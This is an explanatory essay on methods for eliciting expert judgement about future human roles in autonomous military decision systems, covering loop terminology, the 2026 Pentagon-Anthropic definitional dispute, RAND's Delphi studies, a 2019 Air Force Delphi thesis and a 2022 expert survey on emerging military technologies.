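# Methods for studying human roles in highly autonomous military decision systems

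## What a human role is, and how people are asked about its future

Armed forces use software to find targets, plan attacks and guide weapons, and some weapons can complete an attack on their own once a person has switched them on. Governments, officers and researchers want to know which military decisions people will still make in ten, twenty or thirty years. To estimate this, researchers ask officers, engineers, lawyers, forecasters or members of the public, following a fixed procedure so that they can compare and combine the answers. This is called elicitation. It fails when the people answering and the people reading the answers have different human roles in mind, as they often do.

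Software on a warship might track an incoming object, class it as a hostile missile and recommend firing, and an air-defence officer might approve. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, found that operators of such systems often have only a couple of seconds to decide. The navy could truthfully report that a human was involved whether the officer had watched the radar picture for ten minutes and had grounds to trust the classification, or had just seen a red symbol and pressed a button. The report would not show whether the officer could check the sensor data, or what the system would have done if the officer had done nothing. These details matter in practice. Bode's evidence includes three airliners that air defences shot down (in 1988, 2014 and 2020) and two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, and she counts problems between operators and machines among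 the causes of such failures.

### The loop terms and their rivals

Most writers describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". A human is in the loop when they must approve each action, on the loop when they supervise and can intervene, and out of the loop when the system acts and no one can intervene in time. If an officer does nothing, the weapon holds fire when the officer is in the loop but shoots when the officer is on the loop.

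An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Pentagon uses nearly the same definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches the directive's categories to the human's position: out of the loop for autonomous weapons, on the loop for supervised autonomous weapons, and in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons.

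The fit is loose, though. Supervised weapons still count as autonomous, so a reader can't tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether anyone is watching. And a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, which need not be a single target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the drones would have to hunt for them one by one. It is unclear whether the person who approved the formation as a target also approved each tank, and whether a human was in the loop.

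Decision-support systems are software that informs or recommends military decisions that a person formally makes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, from October 2026, separates the decision to start an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of a particular weapon. Some militaries use decision-support systems in the targeting process to recommend targets, which people then accept or reject. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, examine a higher-level decision, whether a government goes to war at all. There too, software could supply predictions and recommendations while people made the final decision. How much control this gives people depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

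Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people should have enough understanding, time and authority over a use of force to be responsible for it. Bode finds broad agreement that some such control is necessary, but very little agreement on how much is enough. The United States rejects the phrase. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons don't meet. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", meaning an informed human decision before the use of force, and it does not require a human in the loop. It is hardly more precise than meaningful human control. Just Security reports that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the setting.

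### The parts of a role

Researchers learn more when they break the role into parts and ask which decision a person makes, at what stage, with how much time and with what information. The first stage is design, when engineers and officials decide what the system may attack. The later stages are authorising a mission, supervising it while it runs, deciding whether to veto an attack, and reviewing the mission afterwards.

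The Phalanx, a gun that has protected American warships from missiles since 1980, shows why the stage matters. Normally a person controls it directly. Horowitz explains that when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode that fires faster than any human could. Nobody approves individual shots in that mode, but a commander has authorised the gun's use and an operator has chosen when to let it run by itself. A researcher who asked only about approval would therefore find almost no human role and miss the substantial one in authorisation.

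Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, expect this pattern to spread. In their five-level scheme, a person using merely assistive software decides directly. At the third level the person oversees and may intervene, at the fourth people exercise authority through design and authorisation, and at the fifth even strategic oversight no longer happens at the moment of action. On their account, people exercise judgement earlier, and deliberation at the point of action disappears. They also define "meaningful human involvement" so that it can be exercised through "upstream design authority". This definition is defensible, but it greatly affects any forecast, because an engineer who set a weapon's limits years before the war could count as meaningfully involved in a strike.

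"How much time" is also ambiguous. It can mean the seconds a person has to decide, or the interval between the human decision and the strike. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported worries about the first from a hearing in Washington in September 2026. Loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find something to dive into, lengthen the second interval. The anti-personnel models that Bode and a colleague examined can stay airborne for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. The person who launches one may have had hours to decide and still not know what it will hit.

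Information is harder to specify in a questionnaire. Bode observes that operators whom automation has turned into supervisors may have nothing useful to do for long stretches and then far too much, and that they may not understand how the system reached its classification. What they need to know also depends on their purpose. Bode lists several purposes that humans have been given in the international debate, including keeping someone accountable, correcting the system's errors, acting as a fail-safe and slowing the process down. For example, an officer needs an independent view of the target to catch errors, but mostly needs permission to wait if the job is to slow the process down.

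### The 2026 dispute over definitions

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, showed how much people can disagree while using the same words. The Pentagon reportedly asked AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In June, a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, which started a second argument, over what the new definitions should be.

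Commentators disagreed about what Anthropic had refused. WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, described weapons that "do not need human oversight to launch attacks". *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), published by Opinio Juris, described weapons that fire "with no human involvement". *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described weapons that would choose whom to kill on their own. Taken literally, these descriptions do not all apply to the same systems, though they sound like paraphrases of one another.

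| System | Autonomous weapon under the directive? | Fires with no human involvement? | Can a person veto each attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | No, an operator switched the mode on | Only if there is time |
| Missile that searches for a target after launch and cannot be recalled | Yes, if nobody picked the target beforehand | No, an operator launched it | No |
| Drone that finds a target and waits for approval | No | No | Yes |
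| Software that recommends targets to an officer | No | No | Yes |

Taken literally, "no human involvement" fits nothing in the table and probably no weapon that an army would buy, since someone always sends the weapon. An expert who reads the phrase literally can be very confident that such weapons will never dominate war, while a colleague using the directive's definition can reply that navies have had them for decades. They disagree because they define such weapons differently, and neither is mistaken about the technology.

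The last row is also disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations article holds that decision-support systems are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the definition should cover any software that can select targets and direct force without an operator, because the lethal decision happens in that software. If the Pentagon adopted that view, the number of systems counted as autonomous weapons could rise without any change on the battlefield, so a forecast of that number would partly be a forecast of how the Pentagon will word its definition.

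International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. American and Chinese experts who have met since 2019 to discuss military AI decided that they needed two glossaries, one from each side; the American one is the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Most survey respondents get no glossary. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by describing a particular weapon and decision instead of using the label.

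### Will, should, and would if

Questions about the future of human roles can be predictive (what will happen), normative (what should happen) or conditional (what would happen under a given policy or technology). Anthropic's refusal shows how easily these are confused. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called it a matter of "ethical red lines", which makes it normative. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them. That objection is at least partly conditional, because better technology could remove it.

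The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft provide a cleaner example. These are uncrewed aircraft that fly with a piloted one, whose pilot still oversees any use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander sends out to find and attack enemy bombers without that oversight. A study could ask:

- Predictive: will the Air Force have fielded such an aircraft by the end of 2040?
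- Normative: should it field one?
- Conditional: if Congress sets a minimum time for human decision before autonomous lethal engagements by 2030, will the Air Force have fielded one by the end of 2040?

The condition is plausible. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes a statutory minimum decision window of this sort, and a Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

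Researchers can check answers to the predictive question against what happens by 2040, provided that the Air Force discloses enough. Events can't settle the normative question, so it matters whom the researchers asked and what reasons those people gave. The conditional question is the most useful to a legislator but the hardest to check, because the forecast can be tested only if Congress passes the law.

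A single prediction can also hide the conditional forecasts behind it. Suppose a forecaster gives the law a 20 per cent chance, and the aircraft a 10 per cent chance with the law and 50 per cent without it. The overall forecast is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42. Someone who sees only "42 per cent" can't tell that the forecaster considers the aircraft five times as likely without the law as with it. That difference doesn't measure the law's effect, because Congress might act only after a terrible accident, which might have kept the aircraft on the ground anyway. To isolate the effect, the question has to hold such circumstances fixed, and few people can do that reliably in their heads.

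Respondents can confuse a forecast with a statement of the rules without noticing. Horowitz complains that senior defence leaders sometimes speak of a requirement for a human in the loop, although the directive contains no such requirement. An officer who has heard this often enough may answer the question "will humans approve each strike in 2040?" by stating what they believe the rules require, even though the answer sounds like a forecast.

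### Why researchers ask instead of watching

Direct observation would be better evidence, but secrecy makes it hard to get. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon has not published the full range of its uses of commercial AI models. Just Security interprets American policy as not currently authorising offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It knows of no reports to the contrary, but also of no official statement that the military isn't deploying them.

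Seeing the weapon also wouldn't establish the human role, which depends on settings and orders that footage of a strike does not reveal. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, to attack without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. STM had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes, according to Bode, so the same drone could have flown in either mode. The human role is also unclear, though less so, for the Altius drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril markets it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would put the operator in the loop.

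Specialists disagree about how autonomous even the weapons already in combat are. Just Security cites reports that Russia's V2U drone can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. CSIS calls the same drone "fully autonomous" but also says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. The second-generation combat aircraft can't be observed yet because nobody has built it.

Researchers therefore have to rely on judgement, which they collect in several ways. In a Delphi study, experts answer repeated anonymous questionnaires and may revise their views after seeing a summary of the group's answers. An expert survey questions a larger number of specialists once, without any exchange between them, to capture the spread of opinion. In structured deliberation, chosen participants discuss set questions or scenarios in workshops, focus groups or table-top exercises, and the organisers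 record the result. This is the best of these methods for learning why people hold a view. Forecasting panels are selected groups, often with proven records, whose members give probabilities for precisely defined events so that researchers can later score their accuracy. Crowd forecasting combines such probabilities from a large group open to volunteers, most of whom will have no direct experience of military targeting.

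## Delphi studies: repeated anonymous rounds

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s in work for the US Air Force. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the experts, four of them economists, began with answers between 50 and 5,000 and ended, several questionnaires later, between 167 and 360. This narrowing suited the method's aim, which Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. But nobody could tell whether the answers had become more accurate, and most later Delphi studies leave the same doubt.

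### The 1964 forecasts of automation and weapons

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method to forecast the next fifty years. They approached about 150 people and divided the 82 who answered into six panels, including one on automation and one on future weapons. Of the 82, 42 were RAND staff or consultants and one was a military officer.

The automation panel expected managers to use automatic decision-making widely for industrial and national planning. The panel's median date for this was 1979, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1977 to 1997. Gordon and Helmer added that such systems might also help to direct combat, but this was their own extrapolation. The weapons panel proposed 58 developments and kept 32 that it considered feasible and effective enough. One was an "automated tactical capability", with battlefield computers,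 robot sentries and TV surveillance as examples. Gordon and Helmer included a highly automated version in their sketch of what the world would be like in 1984.

The study asked panellists when the machines for automated warfare would arrive. The item doesn't specify whether a robot sentry would shoot or only raise the alarm, so two panellists could have agreed on the date while imagining opposite roles for the soldier in charge. One respondent complained that people who agreed on all the technology and politics might still end up at opposite ends of the range because they read the questions differently.

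The weapons panel gave some of its dates three times: assuming unchanged policy, assuming a crash programme, and with no assumption about policy. When panellists had to guess the policy as well, their precision (the inverse of the spread of answers) fell by about 30 per cent. Apparently they agreed more about what engineers could build than about what governments would order. Secrecy also hampered the panel, because members with classified knowledge had to withhold it.

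A panellist also objected that publishing a forecast could change the outcome. Gordon and Helmer replied with a mathematical argument that a forecast can still be correct when people react to it. Suppose that a rival power has a 20 per cent chance of dropping human approval of strikes by 2040 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a probability *x* changes the chance to 0.2 + 0.5*x*, because the rival fears falling behind. If a panel publishes 20 per cent, the chance rises to 30 per cent and the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 40 per cent, the forecast is right, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Gordon and Helmer admitted that a respondent might still prefer influence to accuracy. For example, an officer who wants money for autonomous aircraft has a motive to name an early date.

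In a review for RAND, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) found that many past predictions were right, such as automated translation, and some were clearly wrong, such as the control of gravity.

### How the rounds work

Researchers start a Delphi study by choosing a panel. For a question about human approval of strikes, they might want drone operators, military lawyers and engineers, because each group knows something the others don't. But a lawyer's guess about sensor technology then counts as much as an engineer's. To address this, Gordon and Helmer preferred to have everyone answer every question and also rate their own competence on it.

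In the first round, panellists usually answer open questions by listing developments or obstacles in their own words, and the researchers merge the answers into one list. In the second round, the panellists rate or date each item without knowing who else said what. The researchers then send back the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. The distance between the quartiles is the interquartile range. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) invites anyone whose answer falls outside this range to defend or reconsider it. The other panellists should see these reasons before they revise their own answers. Gordon and Helmer regretted not insisting on this enough, because some minority views disappeared without being considered.

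The researchers also revise their questions, which makes convergence hard to interpret. In the 1964 study, the automation panel was asked to predict when a machine would exist that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. The researchers then explained that "comprehends" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions. The median moved to 1990, and the upper quartile fell from 2025 to 2000. Some panellists may have changed their minds about computers, but others probably changed their answers because they now understood the question.

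The rounds stop after a number fixed in advance, when the panel reaches consensus, or when the answers stop changing. Researchers measure consensus in several ways:

- **Percentage agreement:** the share of panellists who accept a statement or choose the same rating, compared with a threshold set beforehand.
- **Interquartile range:** a narrow range counts as consensus, though researchers have to decide how narrow.
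- **Kendall's W:** a measure for rankings that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone ranks the items identically).

Stability is a different matter. A panel that splits evenly between 2030 and "never", and stays split, is perfectly stable without any consensus.

Gordon and Helmer found that when questions were repeated, the interquartile range of the answers shrank to a median of five-eighths of its original width. The final ranges were still wide. On average, the range was about as long as the time from the study to the predicted event, and it began two-thirds of the way through that time. For an event predicted thirty years away, the middle half of the answers would therefore typically run from twenty to fifty years. A planner who receives only the median would miss most of that uncertainty.

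### Seven experts and a "never"

Suppose seven experts predict the year when a particular force will stop requiring human approval of individual strikes. In the second round, they see the median and spread of the answers, and most move their own towards the median.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2030, 2032, 2035, 2035, 2040, 2050, never | 2032, 2033, 2035, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2050 |
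| Median | 2035 | 2035 |
| Lower and upper quartiles | 2032 and 2050 | 2033 and 2040 |
| Interquartile range | 18 years | 7 years |

The lower quartile here is the middle of the three answers below the median, and the upper quartile is the middle of the three above it. Other conventions give slightly different figures for such a small group.

The median can include an answer of "never" because it only requires ranking the answers, and "never" ranks after every date. An average requires a number for each answer. If the researchers leave "never" out, the average of the other six answers is 2037. If they enter it as 2100, an arbitrary choice, the average rises to 2046. Leaving it out also distorts the spread. The median stays at 2035, but the interquartile range shrinks from 18 years to 8 even though nobody has changed their answer. If two of the seven had said "never", the upper quartile would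 also be "never", and the researchers should report it that way.

If the force drops human approval in 2048, the median is 13 years too early in both rounds. The first interquartile range includes 2048, but the narrower second range doesn't, so the panel has become more confident and less informative. If the force instead keeps human approval for good, the only expert who was right in the first round abandoned the correct answer under the mild pressure of seeing everyone else's.

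Convergence can be useful when experts change their answers in response to each other's reasons. The expert who said "never" might know of a binding law, or might have thought the question asked when the force would drop approval for all strikes, while a colleague thought it asked about the first exception. Another expert could object that the Phalanx gun has fired for decades without approval of individual shots. A good second round would bring out these differences and fix the question's wording, which reporting only the median and quartiles would not do.

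Asking for probabilities also helps, because an expert who would otherwise write "never" can give the event a 10 per cent chance by 2050. Gordon and Helmer had their science panel divide each event's probability among successive periods, and then worked out when each expert reached 50 per cent. The science, automation and space panels also named the year by which they were 90 per cent confident the event would have happened, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 per cent year. If an expert answering in 2026 gave 2035 as the 50 per cent year, the 90 per cent year would be about 2042.

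### The US Air Force study

*United States Air Force Applications of Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (Sigala, 2019) used a Delphi study to ask what Air Force drones would do in twenty years and how autonomously they would operate. Sigala, a captain writing a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, contacted 20 people. Nine agreed to take part and eight finished: three drone pilots, three acquisition specialists (who manage and test new systems) and two professors. Their experience ranged from three to twelve years. Sigala had planned to require at least five years but had trouble finding enough people.

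The first round asked four open, multi-part questions about current missions, future missions and the obstacles to them. The panel suggested 31 future missions, which Sigala grouped into 12 categories. In the second round, the panellists accepted or rejected each mission, rated how autonomous it would be in twenty years, and judged how important each of 30 obstacles was and when it would be overcome. The autonomy scale ran from 1 (no autonomy) through 2 (human in the loop), 3 (shared) and 4 (human on the loop) to 5 (fully autonomous).

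Consensus meant agreement by five of the eight panellists, or 62.5 per cent. This is a low threshold, since a mission would have passed 36 per cent of the time if all eight had tossed coins. Agreement was above the threshold on many missions, and everyone supported cargo, resupply and swarms. Only ballistic missile defence and operations against satellites failed to reach consensus. But the panellists had written the list of missions themselves, so their agreement isn't very surprising.

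A more basic weakness is that panelists could not revise their autonomy ratings in light of the others' ratings. Sigala collected the ratings in the first round but did not show them to the panel, and the study ended after the second round. The study used a Delphi to draw up the list of missions, but on autonomy, the question that matters most here, it was in effect a single-round expert survey. Sigala acknowledged that measuring true convergence would have required a third or fourth round, for which there was no time.

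With that caveat, the panel expected a large shift. For surveillance and reconnaissance, the average rating rose from 2.4 for current missions to above 4 for those in twenty years. Current strike missions mostly got a 1, meaning that a pilot flies the aircraft remotely throughout, while future ones averaged 3.6. The pilots expected less autonomy than the rest of the panel:

| Future mission | Pilots' ratings | Acquisition specialists' and professors' ratings |
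|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and reconnaissance | 2 to 5, average 3.5 | 4 or 5 |
| Refuelling in the air | 3 from two pilots | Average of 4 |
| Cargo and resupply | 1 to 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Small drones covering a battlefield | 2 | 4 |
| Guarding bases | 2 to 4 | 3 or 4 |

Among the strike missions, the panel gave the highest average, 3.9, to drones that accompany a crewed aircraft as decoys or wingmen. It gave the lowest to close air support (attacking enemies near friendly troops). At least one member of each group expected full autonomy in some part of the fight against enemy air defences. Only pilots gave any strike mission a 1.

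Sigala never asked directly which decisions people would keep, so we have to infer the answer from the ratings and comments. A rating of 4 implies that people supervise and can step in. One professor thought that ground troops would not trust automated systems to attack targets close to them. The professor also thought that drones might search for downed aircrew and deliver supplies but not carry out the whole rescue. An acquisition specialist rejected air-to-air combat and close air support as future drone missions because of the legal and technical requirements for humans to work through the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The same specialist gave the wingman a 4. Another acquisition specialist expected the rules of engagement to change if adversaries began doing what the United States was unwilling to do.

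It is hard to say more because the scale does not separate autonomy in flying from autonomy in firing. The guide that Sigala sent to the panel included the Pentagon's three categories of weapon autonomy, but it defined autonomous capabilities as technologies for flying without a pilot on board. A 4 for a strike mission could mean that the aircraft navigates by itself while an officer approves each shot, or that it chooses targets while the officer watches. Level 1 is also confusing, because a pilot who flies the drone and fires its missiles is fully in the loop, yet "human in the loop" is level 2.

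The groups' concerns also differed. Pilots complained about staffing and night shifts, acquisition specialists about cost and testing, and professors about the armed forces' aversion to risk. Sigala left the staffing complaints out of the second round because the study was about autonomy. That was reasonable, but it removed a top concern of the people who do the job. The complaints may also have been relevant to autonomy, since a shortage of pilots is one reason to want aircraft that need fewer of them.

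The pilots expected the least autonomy but were the most optimistic about the technology. They thought better data links and collision avoidance might take as little as five years. Sigala found this contrast interesting. Part of the explanation may be that a reliable data link lets a person keep control from far away, so someone who expects better links has less reason to expect the aircraft to act alone.

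Most of the panel's expectations concern 2039, but a few can be checked now. One pilot doubted that a drone could refuel a crewed aircraft, because of the complexity and the danger. In June 2021 a Boeing MQ-25 test drone refuelled a US Navy fighter in flight. The test showed that this is possible, but not how much autonomy the Air Force will allow. The wingman forecast looks good so far, since the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are meant for roughly that mission. Whether they match the rating of nearly 4 depends on whether the pilot overseeing them approves each shot or only watches.

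The five years that the pilots predicted it would take to solve the data link and collision avoidance problems ended in 2024. Nobody can score that forecast fairly because the study had no resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Data links have presumably improved since 2019, but the questionnaire didn't specify how much improvement would count as solving the problem.

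### Ethical judgement, rank and ordinary meetings

Researchers can also use a Delphi study to ask what people should do. In *Ethical and Participatory Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2025), Vianez, Gomes and colleagues proposed that armed forces use the method for ethical questions, including the rules for AI decision-support systems. Panels of military experts would agree on requirements such as reliability and human oversight, rank the risks, choose safeguards for keeping a human in the loop, and set criteria for later audits. The paper contains no data and recommends trials in simulated and real military settings.

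For example, a panel might consider whether an officer must look at the original sensor images before approving a target that software has recommended. A captain who has done the job may think this is essential, while a colonel thinks it is too slow. The captain might keep quiet in a meeting, but in a Delphi study the captain sees the colonel's view without a name or rank and can answer it on its merits. Vianez and colleagues expect anonymity to reduce the pressure of hierarchy in this way. They also want the commander to keep the final decision, and warn that participants must not use their involvement as a moral shield.

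The argument is plausible, but anonymity doesn't remove every kind of pressure. The organiser usually knows who the panellists are, even if they are anonymous to one another, and an officer may hesitate to criticise policy in a questionnaire that goes back to a superior. In a small community, colleagues may also recognise who made a distinctive argument. Sigala recruited pilots from separate locations partly for this reason. Feedback also creates pressure to agree with the majority, though Gordon and Helmer regarded this as milder than a face-to-face confrontation. This pressure matters even more in ethics than in forecasting, because no later event will show that the majority was wrong. The reasons for disagreement are therefore more useful to a commander than the median response.

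Delphi studies are also slow. Sigala allowed two weeks for the first round alone, and the rounds in 1964 were about two months apart. Vianez and colleagues suggest accelerated versions, but the method is still better suited to writing rules than to deciding what to do about a target in front of an officer.

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments comparing Delphi groups with other kinds of groups. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They did better in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties, when compared with "statistical groups", in which researchers combine members' separate answers without any exchange between members.

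These results are decent evidence that exchanging answers improves on merely pooling them, but only suggestive evidence that a Delphi improves on group discussion. If the methods were equally good and each study without a tie were a coin toss, Delphi would beat pooling in at least twelve out of fourteen studies less than 1 per cent of the time, but would beat discussion in at least five out of six about 11 per cent of the time. Counting wins also ignores how large the studies were and how much better the winners did.

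Even that evidence may not carry over to officers. Rowe and Wright warned that the typical laboratory version differs from the original method in important ways, which makes it hard to generalise about Delphi. Their totals also don't separate the effect of rank from the other differences between a questionnaire and a conversation. An experiment could isolate the effect of rank by giving the same military question to mixed-rank groups, some meeting openly and some answering anonymously, and comparing how often the junior officers disagreed and how often they were right.

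In *Delphi Assessment*, published by RAND itself, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it, except perhaps in informal exercises to generate ideas. Rowe and Wright's review suggests he was too harsh about Delphi's accuracy, but they found no consistent evidence that it outperforms other structured procedures. An army that mainly wants to hear from its captains could first try something simpler, such as having everyone write down an answer before the colonel speaks.

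## Expert surveys answered once

In an expert survey, respondents answer once and separately, so they can't defer to a senior officer or drift towards the group's view. If one of them believes that an armed force will "never" drop human approval of strikes, that answer stays in the results. But respondents who misread a question don't find out. In RAND's 1964 Delphi study, the upper quartile of one forecast moved from 2025 to 2000 after the researchers explained a single word, a correction that a survey answered once doesn't allow.

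Independent answers are valuable because unrelated errors partly cancel out in an average. Suppose 30 experts forecast a date and each is typically wrong by 10 years, in unrelated directions. Their average will typically be wrong by 10/√30, or about 1.8 years. But experts who never confer can still share errors, because they read the same reports and go to the same conferences. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, the typical error of the average is 10 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/30). With a correlation of 0.3, that is 5.7 years, and tripling the number of experts reduces it only to 5.5. Choosing a more varied group of experts would help more.

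### Thirty experts and twelve technologies

For *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022), researchers at a peace research institute in Hamburg surveyed 30 experts on how twelve emerging military technologies would develop by 2040 and what effects they could have. Four of the twelve were uses of AI: in command and intelligence, in weapons, in cyber operations and in information warfare. The others included hypersonic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and synthetic biology. The experts all came from Western Europe or North America, had worked on relevant topics for at least five years, and were paid for taking part. They completed the survey between September and November 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

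There were 54 questions about each technology. Nine were about its maturity in the United States, Russia and China in 2021, 2030 and 2040. Experts rated this using technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in operation). Six open questions covered what was driving the technology or holding it back. The other 39 were about its possible effects. Experts scored each effect from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent") and could explain their score.

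Favaro and colleagues sorted the effects into three measures. Arms race stability means states have no incentive to build more or better nuclear weapons, and crisis stability means they have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. The third measure, humanitarian principles, covers the laws and morals of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and human control over targeting.

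### How the experts scored human control

Experts rated how far a technology could strengthen the ability to "exert meaningful human control over targeting decisions by their own forces" (question 3.7a) and how far it could weaken that ability (question 3.7b). Most effects were paired this way because the same technology can do both. For example, software that recommends targets could show an officer more about a building than any earlier system, but also produce more recommendations than the officer has time to check. An expert could reasonably give it a 4 on both questions.

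Subtracting one score in a pair from the other loses this information. A technology that scores 4 and 4 has a difference of zero, and so does one that scores 0 and 0 because it has nothing to do with targeting. Favaro and colleagues call AI for command and intelligence the most "neutral" of the twelve technologies because its average strengthening and weakening scores were similar. Similar scores could mean that the experts expected little change, or large changes in both directions.

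The word "could" also causes difficulty. One expert might give a severe loss of control a 5 despite thinking it unlikely, while another gives it a 2 because they think it unlikely. Neither score is a probability, so researchers can't use later events to check which expert was right.

The form defined arms race stability and crisis stability but not meaningful human control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that some people take the phrase to mean a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who codes part of the targeting during development. If a weapon picked its own targets within limits its engineers set, someone with the strict reading might give it a 5 for weakening human control. Someone with the loose reading might give it a 1, and the average of 3 would represent neither opinion.

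In November 2021, Favaro and colleagues presented preliminary results to experts in four debriefs, each with fewer than ten experts. A debrief can reveal that two people understood a question differently. But these debriefs were not a second Delphi round, because the experts had already completed their scores and the purpose was to collect comments.

### AI for command and AI for weapons

The experts' scores gave AI for command and intelligence a mixed result and AI for weapons a negative one on every measure:

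| Measure | AI for command and intelligence | AI for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race stability | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Crisis stability | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Humanitarian principles | Weakens | Weakens |

In their comments, the experts suggested that AI for command and intelligence could reduce the risk of accidental escalation by giving commanders a clearer picture, and could help them tell civilians from combatants. But they worried about automation bias and about shorter decision times, which could push a government to use its weapons before it loses them. They also expected AI to provide "convenient cover for decision maker negligence". In all of these cases a person still formally decides, but the experts feared that the person would have too little time, or trust the software too much, for the decision to mean much.

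The surveyed experts worried that AI weapons would take key military decisions out of human control and that autonomous lethal strikes would be inhumane. They also expected flawed targeting data and less accountability. Some thought better precision and information could protect civilians, and several doubted the weapons would perform as well as their advocates hope.

The results don't show that AI is fairly safe for human control when it informs commanders and dangerous when it guides weapons. Only two of the 18 scored questions under humanitarian principles are about human control, so a technology could score negatively on those principles for another reason, such as its effect on accountability. The two favourable verdicts on AI for command and intelligence are about nuclear stability, not targeting. The categories also overlap, because the description of AI for weapons includes "decision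 support for targeting". One expert may have scored a drone that attacks by itself while another scored software that advises an officer.

The contrast is also smaller than it looks in the table. Favaro and colleagues used an algorithm to group the technologies by how similarly the experts had scored them, and these two uses of AI landed in the same group. This is weak evidence, since there were 48 scores per technology but only twelve technologies to group.

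The experts' nationality also matters. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that many of the effects their experts considered positive would improve stability only by strengthening the United States and its allies. A Chinese officer might find better American surveillance much less stabilising.

Favaro and colleagues edited the comments into summaries that usually attribute a point to "experts" without saying how many people made it. They also merged remarks from the forms with remarks experts made in the debriefs after seeing the preliminary results, so some of the comments, unlike the scores, may not be independent.

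### Fourteen answers to a question

Each expert chose which technologies to score. Favaro and colleagues looked for people comfortable with at least five of the twelve, and encouraged them to skip the rest and any irrelevant questions. This is sensible, as a specialist in anti-satellite weapons may know nothing about synthetic biology. But it means that "30 experts" overstates the evidence behind each score. If all 30 had scored all 12 technologies on all 48 questions, there would have been 17,280 scores. There were about 8,000, or an average of roughly 14 per question for each technology.

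It also means that different people scored different technologies. If the experts who chose to score AI for weapons were mostly people who work on banning such weapons, its bad result is partly due to who scored it. Comparing only the experts who scored both AI for weapons and AI for command and intelligence would remove this problem, but the sample would be even smaller.

Favaro and colleagues decided not to ask how confident the experts were, partly because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that hesitant experts are more likely to be right than confident ones. Yet they let each expert's confidence determine what that expert scored. Asking experts to rate their own competence, as Gordon and Helmer did, would have let readers check whether confident and hesitant experts disagreed.

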